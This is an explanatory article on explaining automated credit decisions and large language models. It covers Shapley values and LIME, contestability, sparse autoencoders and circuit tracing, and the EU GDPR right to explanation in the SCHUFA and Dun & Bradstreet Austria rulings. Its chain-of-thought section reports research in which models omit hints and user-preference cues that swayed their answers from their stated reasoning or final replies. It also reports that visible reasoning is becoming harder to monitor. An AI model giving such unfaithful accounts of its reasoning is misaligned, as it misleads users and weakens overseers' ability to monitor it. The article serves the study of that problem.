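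### What Shapley values cannot show

Even when the lender is honest and the calculation is exact, applicants can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a Shapley value. Suppose a model scores people only on income, and gives 50 points at £20,000 and 70 at £40,000. If the reference case earns £20,000, an applicant who earns £40,000 gets a Shapley value of +20 for income. The applicant might conclude that earning more would raise their score, but the score could peak at £35,000 and already be falling at £40,000. The Shapley value would still be +20, because it depends only on the scores at the two incomes.

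Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this for every method with two properties. First, the feature numbers must add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference score. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's number must depend only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Suppose someone uses the numbers from such a method to judge whether a score rises or falls as income increases near a given applicant. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all the models whose score rises, and q the lowest across all those whose score falls. The theorem states that

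p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss gives p = q = ½, which already adds up to 1, so using the feature numbers is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The proof constructs a rising model and a falling model with exactly the same feature numbers, as in the income example.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. The features must take many possible values, which rules out the invented loan model with its yes-or-no features. Some of the reference cases must lie outside the small range of changes the person is asking about. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and many different ways elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition. Linear models do not, and these methods recover their behaviour exactly.

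The result also concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They checked whether the explanations could be used to tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the feature affected the output at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that look only at small changes around the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data like a lender's, but no method did much better than guessing on images. All the models were neural networks, so the tests don't show how well SHAP works on the tree ensembles common in credit scoring.

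Shapley values can still be a correct way to divide up a gap, but they can mislead an applicant who reads them as advice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model on enough altered cases to find out. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features would move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes too steeply, running the model about 20,000 times would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A borrower usually has a much narrower question, such as whether paying off the debt would be enough, and the lender can answer that by running the model once.

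### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Some applicants think the refusal was a mistake, so they don't want advice for next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanation methods cannot show that it was. They count a decision as wrong if the lender would have decided differently had it known the applicant's true probability of repaying. They ask what follows if an explanation conflicts with what a sensible person would expect.

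In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344. The smallest counterfactual was to borrow 38 more, because the tree would have approved a loan of 1,382. Asking for a larger loan shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 was a mistake. If the applicant really was a bad risk, the refusal was correct and the tree was wrong about the larger loan.

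Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If two nearly identical people deserve the same decision and the model treats them differently, the model is wrong about at least one, but the counterfactual does not show which. A similar theorem covers LIME. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough and shows that a higher income lowers an applicant's score where it should raise it, then some of the model's probabilities near that applicant are wrong. The decision can still be right. In their counterexample, an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, the model estimates 80%, and the lender approves anyone above 50%. The estimate is wrong and moves in the wrong direction as the feature changes, yet the applicant and everyone similar get the correct decision. The researchers reach the same conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds short rules sufficient to determine the model's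 decision.

The theorems assume that the person's expectation is correct, which favours the explanation methods. Real expectations are often mistaken. For example, most people would expect two similar applicants to get the same answer, but a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. The theorem on LIME also assumes that the method varies each feature independently and keeps its altered copies close to the original case. None of the theorems covers SHAP, although Freiesleben and colleagues believe their conclusion would hold for other methods too.

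A conflict can be a reason to investigate, even if it is not proof. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this but call such a conflict a very weak signal, because most models are wrong about some people.

They describe three kinds of evidence that can do more. The simplest is proof that the lender used wrong data. Suppose the missed payment on the loan applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. With the correct record, the score is 65, and the lender's rule requires approval. This argument assumes that the model is right, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly object to that assumption.

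An applicant can also offer facts that the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. The researchers prove that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses all the evidence as well as possible. In practice, a lender may have no model that can take the new facts as input, so a person has to judge them.

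The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. One group must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. That is a good reason not to treat the refusal as certain, but it does not show that the refusal was a mistake, because the 70 models may be right.

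In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) also doubt that counterfactuals help much in contesting decisions, and consider them an inefficient way to find errors in data. For example, suppose the debt in the refused loan applicant's data is a false entry. If the lender mentions only the counterfactual about the missed payment, the applicant has no reason to check the debt. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues want the same, and would also let applicants see the data the lender used. They concede that such access could expose a company's trade secrets.

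### What people do with explanations

An explanation shown next to a score should help a loan officer tell good scores from bad ones. Experiments have had mixed results. In the early test by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations helped students notice that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

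*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Participants answered questions on their own, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. If the AI performed as well as it had before, they would have done much better by always accepting its answer.

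The effect of an explanation depends on its type and its reader. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. When the AI was right, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time with a written explanation, compared with 51.0% on average across all conditions. People with experience switched 51.1% of the time with a written explanation, hardly more than their average of 47.1%. Written explanations were still the best type for this group, but people in it followed wrong advice 36.9% of the time, whereas an ideal explanation would persuade people only when the AI was right.

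People tend to accept a long, plausible written explanation without checking it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier studies in which explanations supporting the AI's answer led users to rely on the AI too much. It proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust in the AI is low, to reduce unreasonable doubt without adding to overconfidence.

### Differences between groups

Popoola and Sheppard report research that found explanations to be systematically worse for demographic minorities. An overall fidelity figure can hide this difference, just as it can hide errors about refused applicants. Suppose minority applicants make up a tenth of the total, and a surrogate tree agrees with a lender's model on 97% of majority applicants and 77% of minority applicants. The overall fidelity is 95%, but the tree misdescribes almost one in four decisions about minority applicants.

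A model's reasons for its decisions can also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two approved loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Comparing only approval rates would not reveal this difference.

### What better practice can fix

Defenders of these methods reply that many of the failures come from careless use. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that an explanation is meaningful only alongside them. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers reporting such explanations. On this view, an explanation's dependence on a reference case is not a fault, as long as the report states which case was used.

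A lender could follow this advice by choosing one reference case in advance and using it for every applicant. This would stop staff from picking whichever comparison gave the most convenient reason and would make explanations comparable between applicants, but it would not show that the reference case was the right one. Random variation is easier to deal with, because the lender can run LIME several times and increase the number of altered copies until the main reasons stop changing, although a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model.

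Fidelity tests are supposed to catch unfaithful explanations. A common type replaces the applicant's features with reference values, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the model's score should move quickly towards its score for the reference values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that such tests rank explanation methods differently depending on the reference values used.

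The loan model has the same problem. With a problem-free reference case, the Shapley values rank the missed payment first, then the debt, then the history, but with the high-debt reference case, the history ranks above the debt. The table shows the refused applicant's score, which starts at 40, after each replacement.

| Reference case used in the test | Payment, debt, history | Payment, history, debt |
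|---|---|---|
| No problems | 65, 75, 80 | 65, 70, 80 |
| High debt | 65, 65, 70 | 65, 70, 70 |

Each ranking scores best on the test that uses its own reference case. A lender that tests its explanations this way may only be confirming its initial choice of reference case.

A dishonest lender could follow every item on a checklist and still manipulate its explanations, so an auditor would need access to the model itself and to records of real decisions. The limits that Bilodeau and Freiesleben and their colleagues proved apply even to perfectly calculated explanations, so better practice can't remove them either. An applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help needs the lender to run the model with the debt paid off, and one who never missed a payment needs to see the record that wrongly shows one.

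## Can large language models be explained?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Suppose a lender gives such a model the refused applicant's file as a paragraph: "The applicant missed a payment in March, has high debts and opened her first credit account last year." The model replies "I recommend refusing this loan" and adds three sensible reasons. These reasons are easier to read than a list of Shapley values, but they may not be faithful to what the model computed. Researchers have looked for better evidence in the model's internal calculations and in the reasoning it writes before answering.

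### Why the usual methods fit poorly

The methods that explain a loan model assume a fixed list of named features and a single number as the output. A language model takes tokens as input, which are words or pieces of words, and the effect of each depends on the others. Deleting "missed" from the applicant's file leaves "The applicant a payment in March", which doesn't describe someone who paid on time. LIME and SHAP can still measure how the deletion changes the output, but part of the change may be caused by the broken grammar. A two-page file has over a thousand tokens, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. Treating each sentence as one feature shortens the list, but someone then has to decide what the replacement sentence should say.

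The output is just as hard to explain. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 predictions, each depending on the tokens before it. An explanation of why "refusing" was likely would cover only one of those predictions, and the model could have given the same advice with "declining" or "unfortunately".

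Large language models are hard to explain mainly because the probability of each token comes from billions of multiplications. Randomness adds to the difficulty. The software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations can vary between runs too, which makes a single run weak evidence about how the model works. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, contrasts older algorithms, which a patient reviewer could trace from input to output, with language models, whose outputs are a matter of probability and so "defy step by step tracing". A lender can remove the randomness by setting the software to pick the most probable token every time, but the multiplications would be no easier to follow.

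### Separating the ideas inside a model

Some researchers try to read those calculations directly. As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely has one meaning, unlike M in the invented loan model, where M = 1 always means a missed payment. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

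The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more ideas than it has units. Because any one text involves only a few ideas, the model can store each one as a pattern across many units, and the patterns can overlap without much confusion.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns. Researchers record the activations of the language model on a large number of texts. The autoencoder converts each list of activations, h, into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed pattern per entry, each multiplied by that entry's value. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

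‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations h and the rebuilt ones ĥ. The second part adds up the sizes of the entries in f, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers also limit the size of the patterns, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the entries and enlarging the patterns.

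Suppose the model has only two units, and the pattern for debt is (1, 0), the pattern for dates is (0, 1) and the pattern for bankruptcy is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's activations are (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly in two ways. It could use 0.6 of debt and 0.8 of dates, with entries that add up to 1.4, or bankruptcy alone, with a total of 1. The sparsity penalty favours bankruptcy because its total is lower. This is a sensible guess, but a text about debts and dates could have produced the same activations.

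Bricken and colleagues used this method to split 512 units into more than 4,000 entries, including separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers name an entry by reading the texts that activate it most, so the names are interpretations and can be wrong. The method also loses some information. In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they substituted the rebuilt activations for the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

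### Following a calculation from question to answer

A sparse autoencoder lists the ideas active at one point in a model. Circuit tracing tries to show how some of those ideas lead to others and finally to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a replacement for part of the language model, using sparse entries like those of an autoencoder. For a given question, they calculated how much each active entry contributed to each later one and drew the strongest contributions as a diagram. They then suppressed or swapped the diagram's ideas in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

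A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated entries for Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas entries with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible story, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.

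But tracing gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. Even the successful diagrams covered only part of the calculation. In a smaller research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The method also didn't explain why the model drew on particular earlier words at each step, which may be what an applicant wants to know. Anthropic reported that interpreting a diagram took hours of human work for a text of a few dozen words, and a loan file is far longer.

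Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than a simpler method at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Smith, Rajamanoharan and Conmy reported that a weighted sum of the raw activations, the same kind of formula as a scorecard, did better, especially on requests unlike those it had learned from. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anyone who proposes the separated ideas as evidence for a regulator should first show that they beat the simpler method, although the result doesn't show that those ideas are false.

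### Does written reasoning count as an explanation?

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more likely to explain the answer than reasons given afterwards, because the model generates each word based on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the chain of thought can also be a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

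A large language model's explanation of its answer can be very different from the calculation that produced it. Circuit tracing showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, in which you add the ones and carry the 1.

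Researchers can't trace most answers this way, so they usually test whether a model mentions something they added to influence its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

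Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when they were told they had chosen that option in an earlier conversation.

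These percentages are less exact than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Results also depend on how the answers are marked. On the same 10,276 influenced answers, one automatic marker counted 69.7% as faithful and another 82.6%. By either count, the stated reasoning in many answers omitted something that changed them.

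Models mention the hint less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had been told to select one option and left out their working. Someone who sees only the answer still misses most mentions of the hint. Even business customers may not get the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provided only summaries of it as of May 2026, and what Anthropic showed by default varied by model.

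The latest of these experiments places the hint outside the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for opinions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added signs of the user's views, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. Some of these stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. Depending on the condition, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference.

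When an answer followed a user's preference, all 15 models were less likely to record that decision in their reasoning if they had got the preference through a tool or had to infer it than if the user had stated it in a message. The rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower with the tool than with the message, depending on the model. A lending assistant that looks up an applicant's file would also get its facts through a tool, but the experiment tested users' opinions, not facts about borrowers.

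Attempts to make models disclose more about what influenced their answers have had limited success. Gema and colleagues told the models to say how each source had shaped their answer. This narrowed the difference between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the difference narrowed only because the model disclosed less about the influence of the user's message. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a more direct method, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it runs. The rate at which models acknowledged hints changed substantially in only one model, Gemma-3 12B, where it rose from 47% to 54%.

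### The case for self-explanations

Hint experiments look for failures, and a model might fail them and still give useful explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model then predicted the first one's verdict on a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

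gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. These results count against Debevoise's view that a language model's account of its own answer is almost certainly inaccurate.

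However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) both indicate that the visible reasoning of newer models is becoming less informative.

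### Do different groups get different justifications?

A lender could also make its decision without a language model and use one only to write the letter. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) studied this kind of use by giving five models 80 scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group. The scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. When asked, the models also justified the opposite decision about the same person, so a fluent justification proves little.

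Across 400 pairs of justifications, Veldanda found statistically significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. But the test measured the size of each difference, not its direction. A justification 20 words longer for a woman than for a man and one 20 words shorter would both count as disparities. Two texts about different people will nearly always differ a little, so the result does not show that any group gets worse explanations. Comparing justifications for two names from the same group would show how much the texts vary when the group stays the same.

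Veldanda also checked the direction of the differences, and only 4 of 25 comparisons were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Women got justifications that averaged 17 words longer than men's and contained more separate reasons. Muslims got about 1.5 fewer separate reasons than Christians, in slightly more difficult language, but this comparison rests on only eight scenarios. No difference by race or age was significant.

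The choice of model had a clearer effect. The two versions differed in length by an average of 74 words with the Chinese model Qwen3 32B, and by 13 with Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. Veldanda told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain every decision in equal detail, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. A lender that uses a model to write refusal letters would therefore have to compare letters for different groups itself.

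### What a regulator could ask for

Developers cannot currently give a regulator a complete account of how a large language model reached a decision, but they can provide evidence about how far to trust the model's own account. Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five disclosures in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Three concern explanations: access for qualified outsiders to the full reasoning and details of the model's design, a rating of how readable the reasoning is, and results from several tests of faithfulness. The other two concern how well a monitoring system catches harmful behaviour and how much reading the reasoning helps it do so.

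Davies and Bearman want several faithfulness tests because no single one detects every failure. Hints can expose reasons that a model makes up after settling on an answer. Altering or deleting a step in the reasoning shows whether the answer depended on it. They checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that no company had reported all five items, though each item had been reported by at least one. Much of this evidence came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders could not easily repeat.

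To test an individual decision, a regulator could ask the lender to change a fact and run the model again. The lender might submit the applicant's file 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a sentence saying that she paid on time in March. If refusals fell from 90 to 20, the missed payment mattered, whatever explanation the model generated. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and repeating it reduces the effect of randomness in the model's choice of words. But it covers only the facts that someone thinks to change, and the result may depend on the wording of the new sentence.

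The law firm Debevoise argues that companies can already explain most decisions well enough without knowing how the model works inside. They can record which steps people and software carried out, what data they used and which factors weighed most. The firm compares the model to a loan officer who cannot say exactly how much her view of the economy influenced her decision to refuse a loan. Since nobody demands that precision from her, the firm argues, it would be unreasonable to demand it from a language model.

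The comparison works well for records of process and data. A lender can keep the file it submitted, the instructions it gave, the version of the model, every document the model retrieved, the reply and the name of the employee who approved it. The comparison works less well for the main factors in a decision. Debevoise supposes that a machine could name the two factors that weighed most, but the hint experiments give reason to doubt an answer in the machine's own words. The applicant could use the records to find a false entry in the file, but if every entry was true, the records would not show which one led to the refusal.

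## What explanation can a person demand under EU law?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for more than eight years over whether this right existed, until the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Since 20 November 2026, a separate right has covered consumer credit, and the EU's AI Act contains another. The three rights apply to different decisions, so someone refused a loan may first have to find out how the lender made its decision to know which rights apply.

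### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

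Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that people subject to significant automated decisions, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". A recital is a numbered paragraph in a law's preamble. It helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself.

Articles 13 to 15 are binding and come close to the same thing. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Both require the organisation to tell people about any automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data. These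 duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Later that year Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it would not. They pointed out that the word "explanation" appears only in a recital and lawmakers had removed it from the binding text during negotiations. Organisations have to supply the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time they obtain the data, usually before they have made a decision, so they can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her co-authors thought it should have the same meaning. On their reading, a refused applicant could get a description of the scoring system but not the reasons for her refusal.

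Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest the decision. The timing argument is also weaker for Article 15, because a person can make a request after the refusal, when there is a particular result to explain.

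Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed, because people with a complaint usually want someone to act on it.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, which could have left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency could say that the lender had made the decision, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. After a woman who couldn't get a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had scored her, SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

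The Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an opinion by one of the Court's official advisers, summarises the ruling: calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract with the person. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban, which organisations must respect even if nobody complains.

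In the invented loan model, the cut-off alone settles the outcome. If an agency supplied the scores, it would be making the decision for the purposes of Article 22 and would owe the refused applicant an explanation. This would be less clear if a loan officer weighed her 40 points against other factors and often approved people with low scores. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and the Court did not say how much less a lender could rely on a score and still be relying on it strongly.

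### A refusal over ten euros a month

The case that settled the dispute over the right began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets it did not have to disclose more than it already had. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached her score.

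CK had won, but she still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the score the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, even though the phone company had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. There were clear signs that the agency's account of its assessment was untrue.

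The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need in order to understand the score and check the explanation. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

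The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that this information was accurate. Richard de la Tour reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, with the people's identities included.

For the loan model, such a list would be short. The refused applicant would get the formula and the three facts about herself, and could work out her 40 points by hand. For an ensemble of 500 trees, the same kind of list would let her recalculate her score with a computer but not understand it.

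### What the Court decided

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot make full use of their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Recital 71 creates no rights by itself, but this did not matter because the Court used it to interpret the binding text.

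The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The Court based this definition partly on different language versions of the GDPR. The English version refers to the "logic" of a decision, while the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The controller must also make the explanation concise and easy to understand.

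An organisation therefore can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse to give an explanation by arguing that the calculation is too complex. Official guidelines from 2018, which Richard de la Tour quotes, already stated that "complexity is no excuse". A lender that uses a neural network owes the same explanation as one that uses a scorecard, even though a neural network's decisions are much harder to explain.

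The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find an explanation clear enough if it told the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The lender in the loan example could write that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, or without the high debt. It wouldn't need to choose another person as a reference case, because it would be comparing the applicant only with an altered version of herself.

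The Court offered counterfactuals as an option but did not say how many a lender should give or how to choose them. A lender could therefore leave out the one change the applicant can make.

The word "actually" in the Court's definition seems to rule out explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, such as a sensible reason that a language model wrote without connection to how the lender scored the applicant. The Court applied the idea to CK's contradictory scores. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain how it had reached the real result.

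CK still got less than the expert, Richard de la Tour, had recommended. He had proposed that people receive enough information to check for themselves that the stated method led to the result, and that organisations disclose their criteria and the weight of each. The Court included neither proposal in its answer. It said people can check their personal data for errors by using their right of access to those data, a separate part of Article 15. CK could discover that the agency had her address wrong, but would largely have to trust its account of how the address had affected her score.

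Even the Court's documents differ slightly on this. Under the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding.

### Trade secrets

EU law treats information as a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austria's courts regard profiling algorithms as trade secrets. An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a company's secrets.

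The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a statute, because a country can't decide in advance which interest outweighs the other in every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It should not normally withhold everything, since the GDPR's preamble says that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

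Richard de la Tour expected few such conflicts because organisations don't have to disclose their algorithms. This is plausible for a single explanation, since telling one applicant that she would have scored 65 without a missed payment reveals little about a model with 87 features. But a very simple model would not stay secret for long. The eight scores in the loan table, for example, are enough to work out the whole formula.

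*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weigh their data. But it calls the ruling a first step, because agencies can no longer keep this information from the authorities. The Vienna court had seen a drawback in this arrangement, since people cannot contest the secret part of an explanation if they never see it. An authority can at least compare what the agency told CK with what its model did, which CK could not do herself.

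### How national courts have applied the right

Before 2025, national courts usually required only general information. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes cases in which people asked for source code, algorithms or scoring formulas. The courts concluded that people do not need to be able to recalculate their scores. In practice, companies could disclose only such things as the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation.

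The best-known rulings came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided several cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed these decisions. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as solely automated. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

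The Amsterdam court was more cautious. According to Górski, it required the explanation to give only the weight of each factor across all cases, not its weight in the individual driver's case. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

The weights a model gives to each factor across all cases are a global explanation. For example, a lender could tell every applicant that missed payments count most, then debt, then length of credit history. A refused applicant would not learn from this that paying off her debt would have been enough for approval.

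General weights may no longer be enough, because the Court of Justice has since said that the right covers the result of the decision as well as the mechanism. But the Court interprets EU law and leaves individual cases to national courts, so the amount of detail may continue to vary between countries.

### Solely, involved, on the basis of

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. If a loan officer considers the score, studies the rest of the file and then decides for herself, the lender does not have to explain the logic behind the score. The applicant can still ask for a copy of their data.

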